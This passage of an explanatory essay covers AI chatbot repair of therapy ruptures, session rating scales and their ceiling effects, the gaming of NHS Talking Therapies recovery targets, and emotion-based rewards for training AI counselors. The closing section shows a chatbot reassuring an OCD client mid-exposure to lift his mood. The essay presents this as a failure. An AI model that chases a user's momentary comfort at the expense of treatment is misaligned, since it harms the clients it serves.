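The ratings of the replies are more informative about repair, and they averaged a middling 2.99. The differences between the models were too small to say with confidence that one was better overall. Several professionals thought the replies were a decent first step because they acknowledged the problem and did not make it worse. More often, professionals complained that the chatbot rushed to a solution, assumed what the client felt instead of asking, or sounded scripted. Some thought that agreeing with the client helped in the moment, but others said the chatbot would not challenge the client's thinking or would encourage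 avoidance.

The models also used fewer repair strategies. The professionals as a group used all ten, while Claude used eight and ChatGPT and Gemini each used five. This comparison favors the professionals, who could describe several steps in each answer, while each model had to pick one. Still, Gemini chose to change the task or goal in 11 of the 21 conversations. That is a legitimate strategy, but it carries a risk in treatments that depend on distress. If Marcus said the sessions were making him feel worse, a chatbot that habitually changed the task could end the disagreement by giving up the exposure.

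The professionals did not rate replies written by other therapists for comparison, and they may have given those a 3 as well. Eight of them already had negative views of using AI in mental health counseling, and only five had positive ones. No clients took part, so the study does not show whether a person who had just complained would have felt understood.

It also tested only the first reply after a rupture. Marcus's therapist needed several turns to learn that he wasn't sleeping and that he doubted she had a plan. She could not have known either from his complaint about the numbers. To test whether a language model can repair a rupture, researchers would have to let the conversation continue and see whether the client returned to the difficult task.

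## Session rating scales filled in by clients

Marcus's therapist learned that he was unhappy when he told her. Many clients would say nothing and either carry on or stop coming, so some therapists ask for a written rating at the end of every session, often using the Session Rating Scale (SRS), which has four lines for the client to mark.

The SRS threshold for inviting a client to comment, a total below 36 out of 40, is demanding. In the case study *Racial Imposter Syndrome and Music Performance Anxiety*, the client marked eight out of ten on all four lines in her first session. Most people would consider that a good rating, but her total of 32 was below the threshold. Duncan and Reese (2015), in *The Partners for Change Outcome Management System (PCOMS)*, describe the threshold as a conservative estimate of the score that most clients exceed. A 34 is therefore lower than usual, but it doesn't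 necessarily mean the therapy is failing.

### Pairing session ratings with a measure of progress

The SRS is half of the Partners for Change Outcome Management System (PCOMS), which gives therapists regular feedback from their clients. The other half, the Outcome Rating Scale (ORS), also has four lines and a maximum score of 40, but on it the client rates her own well-being, her close relationships, her work and friendships, and her life overall. She fills in the ORS at the start of a session and the SRS at the end, and the therapist discusses both with her. An ORS score below 25 is in the range typical of people who seek treatment. Duncan and Reese count a change of 6 points or more as reliable, meaning larger than the scale's ordinary fluctuation.

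The scores below are invented session ratings for Ruth, the client with panic attacks, in two versions of her treatment. In one, the therapist reassures her whenever she asks about her heart. In the other, she and the therapist climb the stairs in session four.

| Session | ORS, reassurance | SRS, reassurance | ORS, stairwell | SRS, stairwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 38 | 18 | 38 |
| 4 | 18 | 40 | 18 | 32 |
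| 5 | 17 | 39 | 17 | 35 |
| 6 | 18 | 40 | 21 | 37 |
| 7 | 17 | 40 | 25 | 38 |

A therapist who saw only the session ratings would prefer reassurance. If she also looks at the ORS scores, she can see that Ruth likes her sessions but is not improving. In the stairwell version, Ruth and her therapist discuss her rating of 32, and by session seven Ruth has improved by 7 points.

### How tightly the scores bunch

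Session ratings often have a ceiling effect, meaning that scores bunch at the top of the scale. Meier (2022), in *Investigation of causes of ceiling effects on working alliance measures*, treats a scale as having a ceiling effect if the highest possible score is within two standard deviations of the mean. In a bell-shaped distribution, the highest possible score is about three standard deviations above the mean.

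Meier applied the check to 316 people on parole in a drug treatment study who had rated their alliance with a counselor and with their parole officer. The same check works for other published scores. The table includes an online survey from *Patients’ perspective on the therapeutic relationship and session quality* (Stefana, Fusar-Poli and Vieta, 2024) and a trial at a university counseling center that Duncan and Reese summarize.

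| What people rated | Maximum | Mean | Standard deviation (SD) | SDs from mean to maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parolees: alliance with counselor | 35 | 27.1 | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| Parolees: alliance with parole officer | 35 | 26.9 | 6.2 | 1.3 |
| Survey patients: latest session | 5 | 4.06 | 0.84 | 1.1 |
| Parolees: negative emotions | 40 | 21.5 | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| Counseling center clients: ORS before therapy | 40 | 18.6 | 7.6 | 2.8 |
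| Counseling center clients: ORS after therapy | 40 | 31.3 | 6.6 | 1.3 |

The ORS also has a ceiling effect by the end of therapy, but clients start well below the maximum, so their scores can rise as they improve. By contrast, a client who rates her first session 39 out of 40 on the SRS can only go up by one point.

The SRS shows the same pattern as the alliance ratings in the table. *Ceiling effects indicate a possible threshold structure* examined 2,990 clients with complete SRS ratings for seven sessions and found a ceiling effect that was large at the start and grew slightly. Mean scores also don't show how uniform one client's answers can be. Among Meier's parolees, 13 percent gave their counselor the maximum on all seven items, and 44 percent gave the same answer, whatever it was, to every item.

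### What a ceiling does to a correlation

Suppose eight clients see two therapists, Dr. Park and Dr. Quinn. The third column shows the score each client would give if the SRS had no upper limit, and the fourth shows the score the form allows.

| Client | Therapist | Opinion without a limit | SRS score | PHQ-9 improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Quinn | 36 | 36 | 4 |
| B | Park | 38 | 38 | 6 |
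| C | Park | 40 | 40 | 2 |
| D | Park | 42 | 40 | 7 |
| E | Park | 44 | 40 | 5 |
| F | Quinn | 46 | 40 | 9 |
| G | Quinn | 48 | 40 | 6 |
| H | Quinn | 50 | 40 | 9 |

Clients' opinions of their sessions correlate at 0.66 with their improvement, but their scores on the form correlate at only 0.32. The opinions account for 43 percent of the variance in improvement, and the scores for 10 percent. Six clients with quite different opinions all score 40, so their scores cannot help predict which of them will improve.

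The limit also reverses the therapists' ranking. Dr. Quinn's clients think better of her on average (45 against 41) and improve more (7 points against 5), but on the form she averages 39 and Dr. Park 39.5. This happens because the limit removes most of the credit her three enthusiastic clients would give her, while her one dissatisfied client still lowers her average by the full amount.

A longer scale would help only if clients hold these finer opinions, and Meier suspects that many don't. He thinks a client soon comes to feel that she and her therapist work well together, and from then on she gives high ratings on every item. Her 40 would then mean "this is fine", and a longer line would reveal nothing more.

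### Why clients give such high scores

*Perspectives of the working alliance* notes that clients generally rate the alliance higher than therapists do. Many clients probably like their therapists, but there are several reasons to suspect that some ratings overstate how warmly clients feel.

Clients may give higher ratings out of politeness or gratitude, especially when the therapist is sitting across from them. *The influence of demand characteristics and social desirability on clients' ratings* (2013) tested this by randomly assigning 102 clients to three conditions. Some filled in the SRS in front of the therapist and discussed it immediately. Others filled it in alone and discussed it at the next session. The rest filled it in alone, and their therapist never saw it. According to Duncan and Reese, ratings did not differ between the conditions.

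This trial is the best evidence against the idea that the therapist's presence inflates scores. But with about 34 clients in each group, it could have missed a difference of nearly half a standard deviation, and the ceiling effect would have made any difference harder to detect. The trial also changed only who would see the form. A grateful client may give a high score even when she is alone, because she would feel disloyal giving a low one.

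Meier considers politeness possible but less likely than a real sense of partnership. If people tended to give agreeable answers, he argues, they should have done so on every questionnaire. But only 10 percent of the parolees gave identical answers throughout a questionnaire on their drug problems, and 17 percent did on one about negative emotions. This argument works against a general habit of pleasing people, but less well against politeness toward a particular counselor, because the parolees weren't rating their counselor on those two questionnaires.

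Some clients also have reason to fear the consequences of a low score. Meier notes that parolees may have believed that their answers could affect their parole. They rated their parole officers almost exactly as highly as their counselors, although a parole officer can report a violation. The officers may have been good at their jobs, but a parolee who doubted that the ratings were confidential would also have had good reason to rate them highly.

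Clients outside the criminal justice system may also adjust what they put on a form. *Routine outcome monitoring and clinical feedback in psychotherapy* (McAleavey, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) describes interview research in which some patients said they adjusted their answers to steer treatment or to influence what others thought of them. Some were also suspicious about how their answers would be used. Clients can also conceal things from a therapist they like. For example, the women in validation therapy in the 2002 DBT trial reported their opiate use less accurately than those in DBT.

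Session rating forms may therefore miss the fear of speaking openly that they are meant to detect. Stefana's team asked patients whether they had felt ashamed, wanted to hide, or been afraid to speak their minds during their latest session. Those who reported more of these feelings also rated the session lower (*r* = −0.49), but in a survey that their therapists wouldn't read. A deferential client may still hide her unease on a form that her therapist will see.

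Finally, average ratings can rise because unhappy clients leave. Suppose seven of ten clients always give a 39 and three always give a 27. The average is 35.4. If the three leave, it rises to 39, although no client's rating has changed. In the survey by Stefana and colleagues, patients who had been in therapy for more than two years rated their sessions higher than those in their first three months. This may be because the relationship improves with time, or because the patients who disliked it had left.

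### How well ratings predict improvement

Session ratings predicted improvement less strongly in large samples from ordinary clinics than in the studies that promote the SRS. Duncan and Reese cite a correlation of 0.29 between early SRS scores and outcome, or about 8 percent of the variance. They also cite a study in which third-session SRS scores predicted outcome even after accounting for early improvement, though the effect was small (*d* = 0.25). *The psychometric properties and treatment outcomes associated with two measures* (2023), which used data from routine practice, found that the alliance accounted for at most 2 percent of the variance and that the last rating was the most predictive.

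The largest dataset comes from ACORN, a network of American clinics that share their questionnaire results. Mahon, Brown and Simon (2021), in *The Relationship Between Session-to-Session Change on a Therapeutic Alliance Measure and Outcome*, analyzed 14,134 adults who finished treatment within five sessions. Their alliance ratings were heavily skewed toward the top of the scale. Among the 1,875 who had five sessions, a client's average alliance rating had a correlation of only 0.05 with how much her distress changed. For change in the alliance rating from session two to session five, the correlation was 0.13, which still accounts for less than 2 percent of the variance.

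Since most changes in the ratings were tiny, Mahon and colleagues also grouped them as better, the same or worse. This grouping was the best predictor of how much distress changed from one session to the next. Clients who gave perfect ratings at every session did not have the best results, which fits the suspicion that some of them were too polite to complain. As in other alliance research, the direction of causation is uncertain.

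Clients who left the alliance questions blank improved less, and the difference was significant at sessions two and three. A client may leave a question blank because she is in a hurry or because she doesn't want to write down what she thinks. Mahon and colleagues advise therapists to notice blanks in case they point to a rupture in the alliance.

ACORN clinics ask about the alliance at the start of the next session, so a client who quits because of a session never rates it. Of 41,171 adults who began treatment with scores in the clinical range, only 25,719 filled in the questionnaire at least twice. Many of the others may have had good reasons to stop, but their views of their last session are missing.

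### When one person rates both things at once

Some studies report much stronger links because they compare one rating with another. Stefana's team asked 700 American patients to rate their relationship with their therapist (the alliance) and the quality of their latest session. Patients who rated the alliance higher also tended to rate the session higher (*r* = 0.74).

Stefana and colleagues write that four aspects of the relationship together accounted for 30 percent of the variance in session ratings. That figure is probably a mistake, because their regression results give 58 percent. The alliance alone would account for 55 percent, since its correlation with session ratings was 0.74.

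Neither percentage shows that a good relationship makes a session effective. Each patient answered both sets of questions in one sitting, so a generous mood would raise both scores. The questions also overlap. In one alliance item, the patient rates whether the session made her clearer about how she might change, and in the session questionnaire she rates how helpful and valuable the session was. She could hardly answer yes to one and no to the other. The study is therefore better evidence about what influences session ratings than about what sessions achieve.

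### Trials of giving the scores to therapists

Even a weak predictor could be useful if it alerts therapists to problems they would otherwise miss. *Routine Outcome Monitoring* (Barkham, de Jong and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 40 therapists tried to predict which of their 550 clients would end up worse. Forty clients did. The therapists named three clients and were right about one, while a statistical method identified 36 of the 40. That count does not include false alarms, and a method that flagged all 550 clients would have identified all 40. But the therapists underestimated how many clients would end up worse, even though the researchers had told them to expect about 8 percent.

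Early trials of PCOMS were very favorable. In one, researchers randomly assigned 205 couples to therapy with or without the system. Clients with PCOMS improved by 8.3 points on the ORS, compared with 3.1 points for the others. In the trials that Duncan and Reese list, effect sizes ranged from 0.28 to 0.54. Duncan receives royalties from group licenses for the scales and profits from the software.

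A later meta-analysis had less favorable results. *The effect of using the Partners for Change Outcome Management System* (2018) pooled 18 studies with 2,910 participants and found a small average benefit (*g* = 0.27). The effect was 0.45 in counseling settings and 0.10 in psychiatric settings, where it could be due to chance.

Clients in counseling may benefit more because their problems are milder. However, almost all of the counseling studies came from researchers with a favorable view of PCOMS, and used the ORS as their only outcome measure. Relying on the ORS alone is a serious weakness because clients in the PCOMS groups had repeatedly discussed their ORS scores with their therapists and knew how their therapists would interpret higher scores. Some may therefore have rated themselves more generously, and the researchers would have counted this as recovery.

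Two results are harder to dismiss. In the trial of 205 couples, those whose therapists used PCOMS were more likely to be together six months later. In a trial of group treatment for soldiers with substance abuse problems, commanding officers gave better ratings to soldiers in the PCOMS groups, without knowing which treatment each soldier had received. But the therapists in that trial received only graphs of ORS scores, and the soldiers filled in no session ratings, so the SRS cannot explain that result.

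The broadest evidence concerns progress feedback in general, collected with many different questionnaires. *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out* (de Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021) pooled 58 studies with 21,699 patients. Treatment with feedback reduced symptoms slightly more than treatment without it (*d* = 0.15), which is a little under one point on the PHQ-9 if scores have a standard deviation of 6. Feedback also reduced dropout slightly (odds ratio 1.19 in favor of feedback). At that rate, a clinic where 30 percent of clients drop out could expect about 26.5 percent to drop out with feedback.

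In theory, feedback works because therapists change the treatment when a client's progress differs from what they expected. Clients who are off track should then benefit most. Some earlier reviews found that they did, especially when therapists also received tools for working out what was wrong. But in the 58 studies, the effect for these clients was 0.17, hardly larger than the average. Perhaps many therapists never acted on the scores. De Jong and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only half the therapists actively used the reports, and only their clients benefited.

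The small average benefit is still worthwhile because questionnaires cost little. McAleavey and colleagues judge that feedback probably helps but caution that many of the studies are small or of low quality. The trials also mostly concern symptoms and functioning. A trial could isolate the value of session ratings by giving every therapist the ORS scores, adding the SRS for a randomly chosen half of them, and measuring the outcome with a questionnaire that nobody discusses in therapy.

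### A low score as a prompt, a high score as a goal

After the stairwell exercise, Ruth rates the session 32. She marks 9.5 for feeling heard, 9 for the topics, 8 for the session overall and 5.5 for the therapist's approach. Her therapist points to the lowest mark and asks what was missing. "I get why we climb the stairs," Ruth says. "I don't get why I couldn't sit down." The therapist explains that Ruth usually sits down to escape the feeling, so she never finds out that her heart slows while she is standing. They agree that next week Ruth will decide beforehand how many flights to climb.

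Ruth's score of 32 had served its purpose once she and her therapist had that conversation. It was useful because she rated the session honestly and the therapist was free to continue with the stairs. Barkham and colleagues recommend using any score this way, with the therapist offering it for the client to confirm, question or qualify.

If the clinic expected every therapist to average 38, Ruth's therapist could try to raise her scores by explaining exercises better. She could also let Ruth sit down, spend the hour on Ruth's mother, watch while Ruth marks the lines, or skip the form after a difficult session. Most of these are easier than explaining well, and a manager who sees only the average couldn't tell which she chose. Like any score tied to an official target, the rating would become less informative once people had a reason to raise it.

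A score used as a goal also has to be more accurate than one used as a prompt for discussion. *Racial Imposter Syndrome and Music Performance Anxiety* reports correlations of 0.54 to 0.70 between SRS scores that the same clients gave on different occasions. Some of the variation reflects real changes in how sessions went, and some is noise. If Ruth gives a 35 because she had a headache, her therapist spends two minutes asking about it. If the clinic uses that 35 to decide who gets a raise, the therapist could miss out on it because of the headache, and she has a reason to keep Ruth off the stairs.

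## Recovery targets in NHS Talking Therapies

NHS Talking Therapies, England's national therapy program for anxiety and depression, judges its services by changes in clients' symptoms, not by session ratings. It began in 2008 and was called Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT) until 2023. Adults can refer themselves or be referred by their doctor. Many start with guided self-help and move on to full therapy if they don't recover, but people with PTSD, social anxiety or more severe depression should get full therapy from the start. In 2022–23 the services saw 1.24 million people, and more than 664,000 of them had a course of treatment.

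Clients fill in the PHQ-9 and an anxiety questionnaire at every session, along with a short measure of how far their problems interfere with work, home and social life. Services send the results to NHS England, which publishes national and local figures every month. According to NHS England's manual, most therapy services used to ask for scores only at the beginning and end of treatment. Clients who left unexpectedly gave no final score, and because they tended to have done worse, services overestimated their success. Now services can use the last score a client gave, and the program has outcome data on 98.5 percent of people who have a course of treatment.

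The official results compare only a client's first and last scores, which suits treatments that cause distress along the way. If Ruth's anxiety rises for two weeks after the stairwell and then falls, the rise does not count against her therapist unless she leaves therapy during those two weeks.

### Recovery and reliable change

A client is "at caseness" if her score on either questionnaire is high enough to indicate a clinical case, which means at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or 8 on the GAD-7. For some conditions, a more specific questionnaire replaces the GAD-7 and has its own threshold. The program then uses three definitions:

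- Recovery: the client was at caseness on at least one measure at the start and is below the threshold on both at the end.
- Reliable improvement: at least one score has fallen by a reliable amount, and neither has risen by a reliable amount.
- Reliable recovery: the client meets both definitions.

A change in score counts as reliable if it is larger than measurement error. The threshold is 6 points on the PHQ-9 and 4 on the GAD-7. Three invented clients show how the definitions can give different results.

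| Client | PHQ-9 | GAD-7 | Recovered | Reliably improved | Reliably recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megan | 11 to 9 | 6 to 6 | Yes | No | No |
| Colin | 25 to 12 | 15 to 9 | No | Yes | No |
| Anita | 16 to 9 | 11 to 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Megan counts as recovered, but her two-point drop could come from a change in one answer, if she slept badly on more than half the days in March and on none in May. Colin has gone from severe to moderate depression and may be back at work, but a service judged on recovery gets no credit for his improvement.

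The size of a reliable change varies a lot between questionnaires. On the Obsessive-Compulsive Inventory, which the program uses for OCD, the threshold for a case is 40 and a reliable change is 32 points. Tom's score could fall from 65 to 35, well below the threshold, but the drop would be two points too small to be reliable. He would then count as reliably improved only if his depression score also fell by six points.

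NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors, Performance May 2026* (2026) shows how these definitions determine the national rates. In May, 50,884 referrals finished a course of treatment, and 2,136 of those were not at caseness when they started. The two recovery rates exclude those 2,136 because people who did not start at caseness cannot count as recovered.

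| Measure | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 24,704 ÷ (50,884 − 2,136) | 50.7% |
| Reliable recovery | 23,425 ÷ (50,884 − 2,136) | 48.1% |
| Reliable improvement | 34,905 ÷ 50,884 | 68.6% |

About 1,300 people recovered without reliably improving, as Megan did. Far more people, between 9,300 and 11,500, were like Colin: they started as clinical cases and reliably improved without reliably recovering. The exact number depends on how many of the 2,136 milder clients also improved.

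### From one target to two

For years the program's main target was for at least half of the people who completed treatment to recover. The program first met it in January 2017. Since April 2024 the national standards have used reliable recovery and reliable improvement instead.

According to the manual, services track improvement as well as recovery because many clients get significantly better without fully recovering, and some drop below the recovery threshold with only "minimal improvement". The new standards came with funding from the government's 2023 Autumn Statement for more therapists and more sessions per client. Under the previous plan, services counted everyone who attended at least once. Referrals reached record levels, but many of the people counted never had a course of treatment.

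The targets rise in steps. The Royal College of Psychiatrists dates the 48 percent target for reliable recovery to the 2024/25 planning guidance, and NHS Providers' *On the day briefing* (2025) shows the later changes. The current figures come from NHS England's *Medium Term Planning Framework*, and the June results come from its *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors, Performance June 2026* (2026).

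| | Reliable recovery | Reliable improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Target before 2026/27 | 48% | 67% |
| Target for 2026/27 | 51% | 69% |
| Target for 2028/29 | 53% | 71% |
| Result for June 2026 | 48.1% | 68.5% |

NHS England gives inconsistent figures for its current targets. Its *Service standards* lists 51 percent for reliable recovery and 69 percent for reliable improvement in one place, but 50 and 68 percent in another. The May statistics use the lower pair. June's reliable recovery rate was below both versions of its target, while the reliable improvement rate met only the lower version. The May recovery rate of 50.7 percent would have met the old 50 percent recovery target.

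In June, 26,698 of 55,518 people who started as clinical cases reliably recovered (48.1 percent), so the program would have needed about 1,600 more to reach 51 percent. The rate was 45.8 percent in December 2025 (NHS England, 2026). With about 50,000 people in each month's figures, a difference of more than two points is too large to be chance, but it could reflect the time of year or a different mix of clients as easily as better therapy.

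### Who is in the denominator

The 48.1 percent describes people who finished a course of treatment, and most referrals never get that far.

| June 2026 | Referrals | Share of all that ended |
|---|---|---|
| Ended for any reason | 160,175 | 100% |
| Finished a course of treatment | 58,029 | 36% |
| Finished, having started at caseness | 55,518 | 35% |
| Reliably recovered | 26,698 | 17% |

About one in two treated cases reliably recovered, but only one in six referrals ended in reliable recovery. The lower figure would be an unfair measure of the therapy, because some of the people referred needed only advice, some belonged in another service, and some never came to an appointment. It may still be useful to someone wondering what will happen if she refers herself.

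A client counts as having "finished a course" if she had at least two clinical sessions before discharge. A client who quits in anger after the second session has therefore finished, and her last score goes into the results. All three outcome rates exclude clients who quit after the first session.

Suppose 100 people with depression start at a clinic. Twenty leave after one session, and 40 of the remaining 80 reliably recover, so the clinic reports a reliable recovery rate of 50 percent. If those twenty had each attended a second session without getting any better, the clinic would report 40 percent, even though it treated everyone else the same way.

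PoliticsHome's *Falling Mental Health Waiting Lists "Skewed" By Drop-Outs* reports therapists' complaint that the official data include hundreds of thousands of people who dropped out without any follow-up, which helps the program meet its targets for waiting lists and recovery. The complaint is more convincing for waiting lists than for recovery, because someone who leaves after two sessions shortens the queue but usually lowers the recovery rate, unless she already felt better by the second session.

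The figures also count referrals rather than people, and OpenSAFELY notes that some patients appear in more than one monthly report. A client who recovers by March, relapses in May and recovers again by August could add two recoveries to the year's total. The outcome rates include no scores from after treatment, so they do not show how long a recovery lasts.

### How a rate can rise without better care

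Most managers presumably try to improve their service's recovery figures by giving clients better treatment. A service can also improve its figures in ways that don't help clients, and the manual warns against several of these.

Staff could influence how clients answer. A therapist might go through the form with a client and suggest that "several days" sounds about right, or ask her to fill it in again. Because answers vary, repeating the form raises the chance of getting at least one score below the threshold. If a client has a 30 percent chance of scoring below it on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, she has a 66 percent chance of doing so at least once in three attempts.

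The timing of discharge matters for the same reason. Suppose a client's PHQ-9 scores over five sessions are 16, 14, 12, 9 and 13. If his therapist discharges him after the fourth session, his score has fallen seven points to below the threshold, and he counts as a reliable recovery. If he leaves after the fifth, he counts as neither recovered nor reliably improved. Under the manual, services should not discharge people as soon as they reach the threshold, because they may not have learned enough to stay well. In *Slaves to the machine*, an article from the British counselors' association BACP, a trainer describes encouraging counselors to object when a case manager says a client must leave because her scores are reaching recovery.

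Whether a client counts as recovered can also depend on the questionnaire used. Ruth has panic disorder, so the official calculation should use the Panic Disorder Severity Scale, where a score of 8 or more indicates a case. If that score is missing, the calculation uses the GAD-7 instead. Suppose her panic score falls from 15 to 9 and her GAD-7 score from 11 to 6, while her PHQ-9 stays at 5. She has reliably recovered on the GAD-7 but not on the panic scale. Her therapist would improve the clinic's figures by not giving her the panic scale, and might then discharge her while she was still avoiding stairs.

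NHS England encourages therapists to use the questionnaire specific to a client's disorder. Its analyses found that clients with panic disorder, PTSD, social anxiety or OCD had better outcomes and less disability when therapists did so. It suggests that these forms keep therapists focused on the main problem. This is plausible, but therapists who remember the right form may also be more careful in other ways that improve outcomes.

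Selecting clients is harder to detect, because the scores can be accurate. For example, a service might treat 100 people with moderate depression, of whom 60 percent reliably recover, and 100 with severe depression, of whom 30 percent do. Its overall recovery rate would be 45 percent. If it turned away half of the severe group, the rate would rise to 50 percent, but the number of people who recover would fall from 90 to 75.

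The BACP article describes this kind of pressure. Gillian Proctor and her team interviewed 15 counselors in the program, who described services "cherrypicking" clients likely to recover. Another counselor, who had worked mainly with refugees and asylum seekers for ten years, said managers ended that work because those clients' recovery rates were lowering the service's results. These are only a few accounts, and some of the counselors may have volunteered because they were unhappy. But the article also cites a 2016 study by Jaime Delgadillo and others that found services in poorer areas were far less likely to reach the recovery target, which would give managers there a reason to be selective even if their therapists were excellent.

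The newer measures remove some of these openings. Megan's two-point change no longer counts toward a target. But reliable recovery still makes clients with severe symptoms less attractive to services. A client whose PHQ-9 score starts between 10 and 15 needs it to drop by six points, while Colin, who started at 25, needed a drop of sixteen. Reliable improvement requires a six-point drop from both. An inner-city service manager quoted in the BACP article wanted reliable improvement to be the main target because it measures how far clients have moved from where they began.

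Reliable improvement is also an imperfect measure, because people often seek help when they feel worst and some would have scored lower a few weeks later without treatment. Those who start with very high scores are also the people whose scores can fall the furthest.

A service can also increase its number of courses of treatment without treating anyone more thoroughly. The manual's example is offering only one workshop after an assessment interview, which technically counts as two sessions.

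### Staff reports of pressure to manipulate data

The most often cited figure on manipulation comes from one of four surveys of therapists that Elizabeth Cotton, a psychotherapist and researcher at Cardiff Metropolitan University, carried out between 2016 and 2020. In the 2019 survey, 41 percent of 650 workers in the program said they had been asked to manipulate data about patients' progress, according to the British Sociological Association (2021), which publicized her conference talk. Some said managers had encouraged them to coach patients toward positive answers or to repeat questionnaires until the answers improved. Some therapists were encouraged to fill in the data themselves when patients left without notice. One therapist's manager had suggested filling in clients' forms to improve the results. Another therapist had been told not to upload questionnaires that showed a specific anxiety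 disorder, so that the service could discharge people and count them as recovered, and said people often came back within weeks.

The 41 percent comes to about 267 people, which is too many to dismiss as a few bad managers, but it can't be assumed to hold for the whole workforce. Cotton's *The ‘Uberisation’ of mental health services is a threat to our wellbeing* describes it only as an online survey, and neither it nor the association's account explains how she recruited the respondents or how many people did not respond. Staff with a grievance are more likely to answer a survey about working conditions. The program has trained and deployed more than 10,000 therapists and practitioners, so if nobody outside the survey had ever had such a request, the true figure would be under 3 percent. It could also be close to 41 percent, or higher if the most worn-out staff had already left.

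The survey question also covers a wide range of behavior. Cotton's examples include recovery rates, attendance and repeated assessments. Filling in a form for a patient who has stopped attending is fabrication, but repeating an assessment may be proper if the patient misread the questions the first time. Staff who were asked to manipulate data may have refused.

In *NHS mental health therapists pressurised to exaggerate success rates, expert claims* (Dalton, 2021), Claire Murdoch, then the NHS's national mental health director, replied that patients give their views on the service outside their sessions, when the therapist is not present. She said therapists with concerns about data collection should report them to their professional body.

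Her reply mostly concerns the patient experience questionnaire, which asks what people thought of their care, whereas recovery rates come from the symptom questionnaires. Under the NHS England standards, patients should indeed never complete the experience questionnaire in front of the clinician. Patients often fill in the symptom questionnaires online beforehand, but the manual allows clinicians to have them completed during a session. The accusation may have caused some of the confusion, since the association's account refers to questionnaires about patients' views of the service, while Cotton's own article refers to questionnaires about how patients are doing after each session.

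### The case for the published scores

The program publishes enough data for critics to check its calculations. It can report outcomes for 98 percent of the people it treated, which few therapy services anywhere could do. It counts a client with no final score as not recovered, so a service can't improve its recovery rate by losing the forms of people who did badly. Because therapy can do harm, the program also reports reliable deterioration, the opposite of reliable improvement, and tells local health authorities to investigate unusually high rates.

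Because local results are published, researchers can look for reasons why some services do better. David Clark and colleagues used the public data to identify features of services that might affect their results (Mad in America, 2017). Clark is the program's national clinical adviser, so he has an interest in its success, but anyone who doubts his conclusions can download the same figures. One lesson the manual draws from such data is that people are more likely to benefit if treatment starts promptly.

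These are still comparisons between services that differ in many ways. A clinic with short waiting times may also have richer clients or a better manager. The national rates have no comparison group, so they can't show how many people would have recovered without therapy. According to the manual, outcomes are broadly in line with those expected from clinical trials. That is encouraging, but the trials compared treatment with something else to establish that it works.

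Brief treatment and firm targets can also be defended on grounds of fairness. Vicki Palmer, a counselor who runs one of the services, argues in the BACP article that long therapy for a few people would block access for everyone else. She credits the program with making therapy available to most people in England, often for twelve sessions or more. A service with unlimited sessions and no scores might please its counselors but still leave thousands of people waiting.

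This evidence doesn't establish how common manipulation is. Cotton asked staff about requests, and Proctor's team interviewed counselors about their experiences, but neither checked those accounts against clinical records. Auditors could start by looking for an unusual number of final PHQ-9 scores at 9 and very few at 10. This pattern would not prove that staff had altered anything, since discharging people as soon as they cross the threshold would also produce it. Auditors could also look for several questionnaires from one client on the same day and for specific anxiety scores that disappear shortly before discharge. The most direct check would be for someone outside the service to ask randomly chosen clients the same questions again a month after they left. Some would have relapsed naturally, so auditors would have to compare services. They would have reason to examine a clinic's records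 more closely if its clients' scores rose back above the threshold much more often than those of similar clients elsewhere.

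## AI counselors trained on clients' reactions during a conversation

NHS Talking Therapies judges treatment by comparing a client's first and last symptom scores. Several recent projects train AI counselors on much faster feedback: how a client seems to feel after each reply or at the end of one conversation. Often the client is another language model playing a person with a problem. A simulated client can go through thousands of trial conversations without anyone getting hurt, and it can give a score after every reply. But that score could fall because the counselor was clumsy or because it rightly asked the client to do something hard.

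### Three rewards built on emotion

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, used the simplest of these rewards. A language model plays a user with a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply, it works through how the user would react, updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 and writes the next message. The reward for the whole conversation is

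reward = final emotion score ÷ 100

The conversation lasts up to ten turns and ends early if the score drops to zero. Wang and colleagues told the AI in training that it was chatting with a friend and should improve the friend's mood or bring the two of them closer. They were therefore teaching supportive conversation rather than therapy. By their own measure they succeeded, raising a small open model's score on a test of emotional support from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of the best commercial model listed.

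However, by default the same language model played the users in both training and testing, so part of the gain may come from learning what that particular model responds well to. The researchers call the reward "verifiable" because each change in the score follows from reasoning that a developer can read. They also cite evidence that the scores correlate with an established questionnaire about helping relationships. This supports the score as a measure of warmth, but it doesn't show whether users are better off a month later.

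In *When Clients Stop Following*, Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) designed a reward for counseling based on CBT. One part of their system chooses among 15 strategies, such as encouragement, explanation and confrontation, and a second part writes the reply. They used the reward, which has five rules, to train the first part.

| What happens after a reply | Points |
|---|---|
| The client's emotion improves | In proportion to the rise, up to +1 |
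| The client's emotion worsens | In proportion to the fall, down to −1 |
| The counseling moves forward, for example from homework review to setting an agenda | +0.5 |
| The counseling moves forward while the client's emotion is above 70 | +2.5 |
| The counselor strays from the current stage | −0.1 |

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DELTA*, reward emotional match instead of improvement. Software estimates how strongly the client's face, voice and words each express eight emotions, and does the same for the text of the counselor's reply. It then measures the distance *d* between the reply and each of the client's three channels, where 0 means an identical mix of emotions. The reward is a weighted average of the three similarities:

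reward = [*w*₁(1 − *d*₁) + *w*₂(1 − *d*₂) + *w*₃(1 − *d*₃)] ÷ (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃)

One advantage of this design over the other two is that it gives a counselor no extra reward for cheering people up. A breezy reply to a grieving client would score badly. Yang and colleagues want replies to suit the client's feelings without rigidly mirroring them, but their formula rewards exact mirroring most. Suppose there were only two emotions, and the client's face, voice and words were all rated 80 percent fear and 20 percent calm. A reply with the same mix would score 1, while one with 20 percent fear and 80 percent calm would score about 0.47 (using logarithms to base 2), even though a frightened client might do better with a calm counselor.

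### A hard exchange and a comforting one

Tom, the client who fears catching herpes from doorknobs, is doing exposure homework with a chatbot. They have agreed that he will grip a café's restroom door handle, sit down without washing his hands, and leave his questions about infection unanswered. He predicts he will wash his hands within ten minutes. From his table, he writes, "Can you really not catch it from a handle?" His emotion score is 50.

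A comforting chatbot tells him he can't. When he mentions the cut on his thumb, it says the cut makes no difference. Then it sums up how well he has done and suggests a quiet evening as homework.

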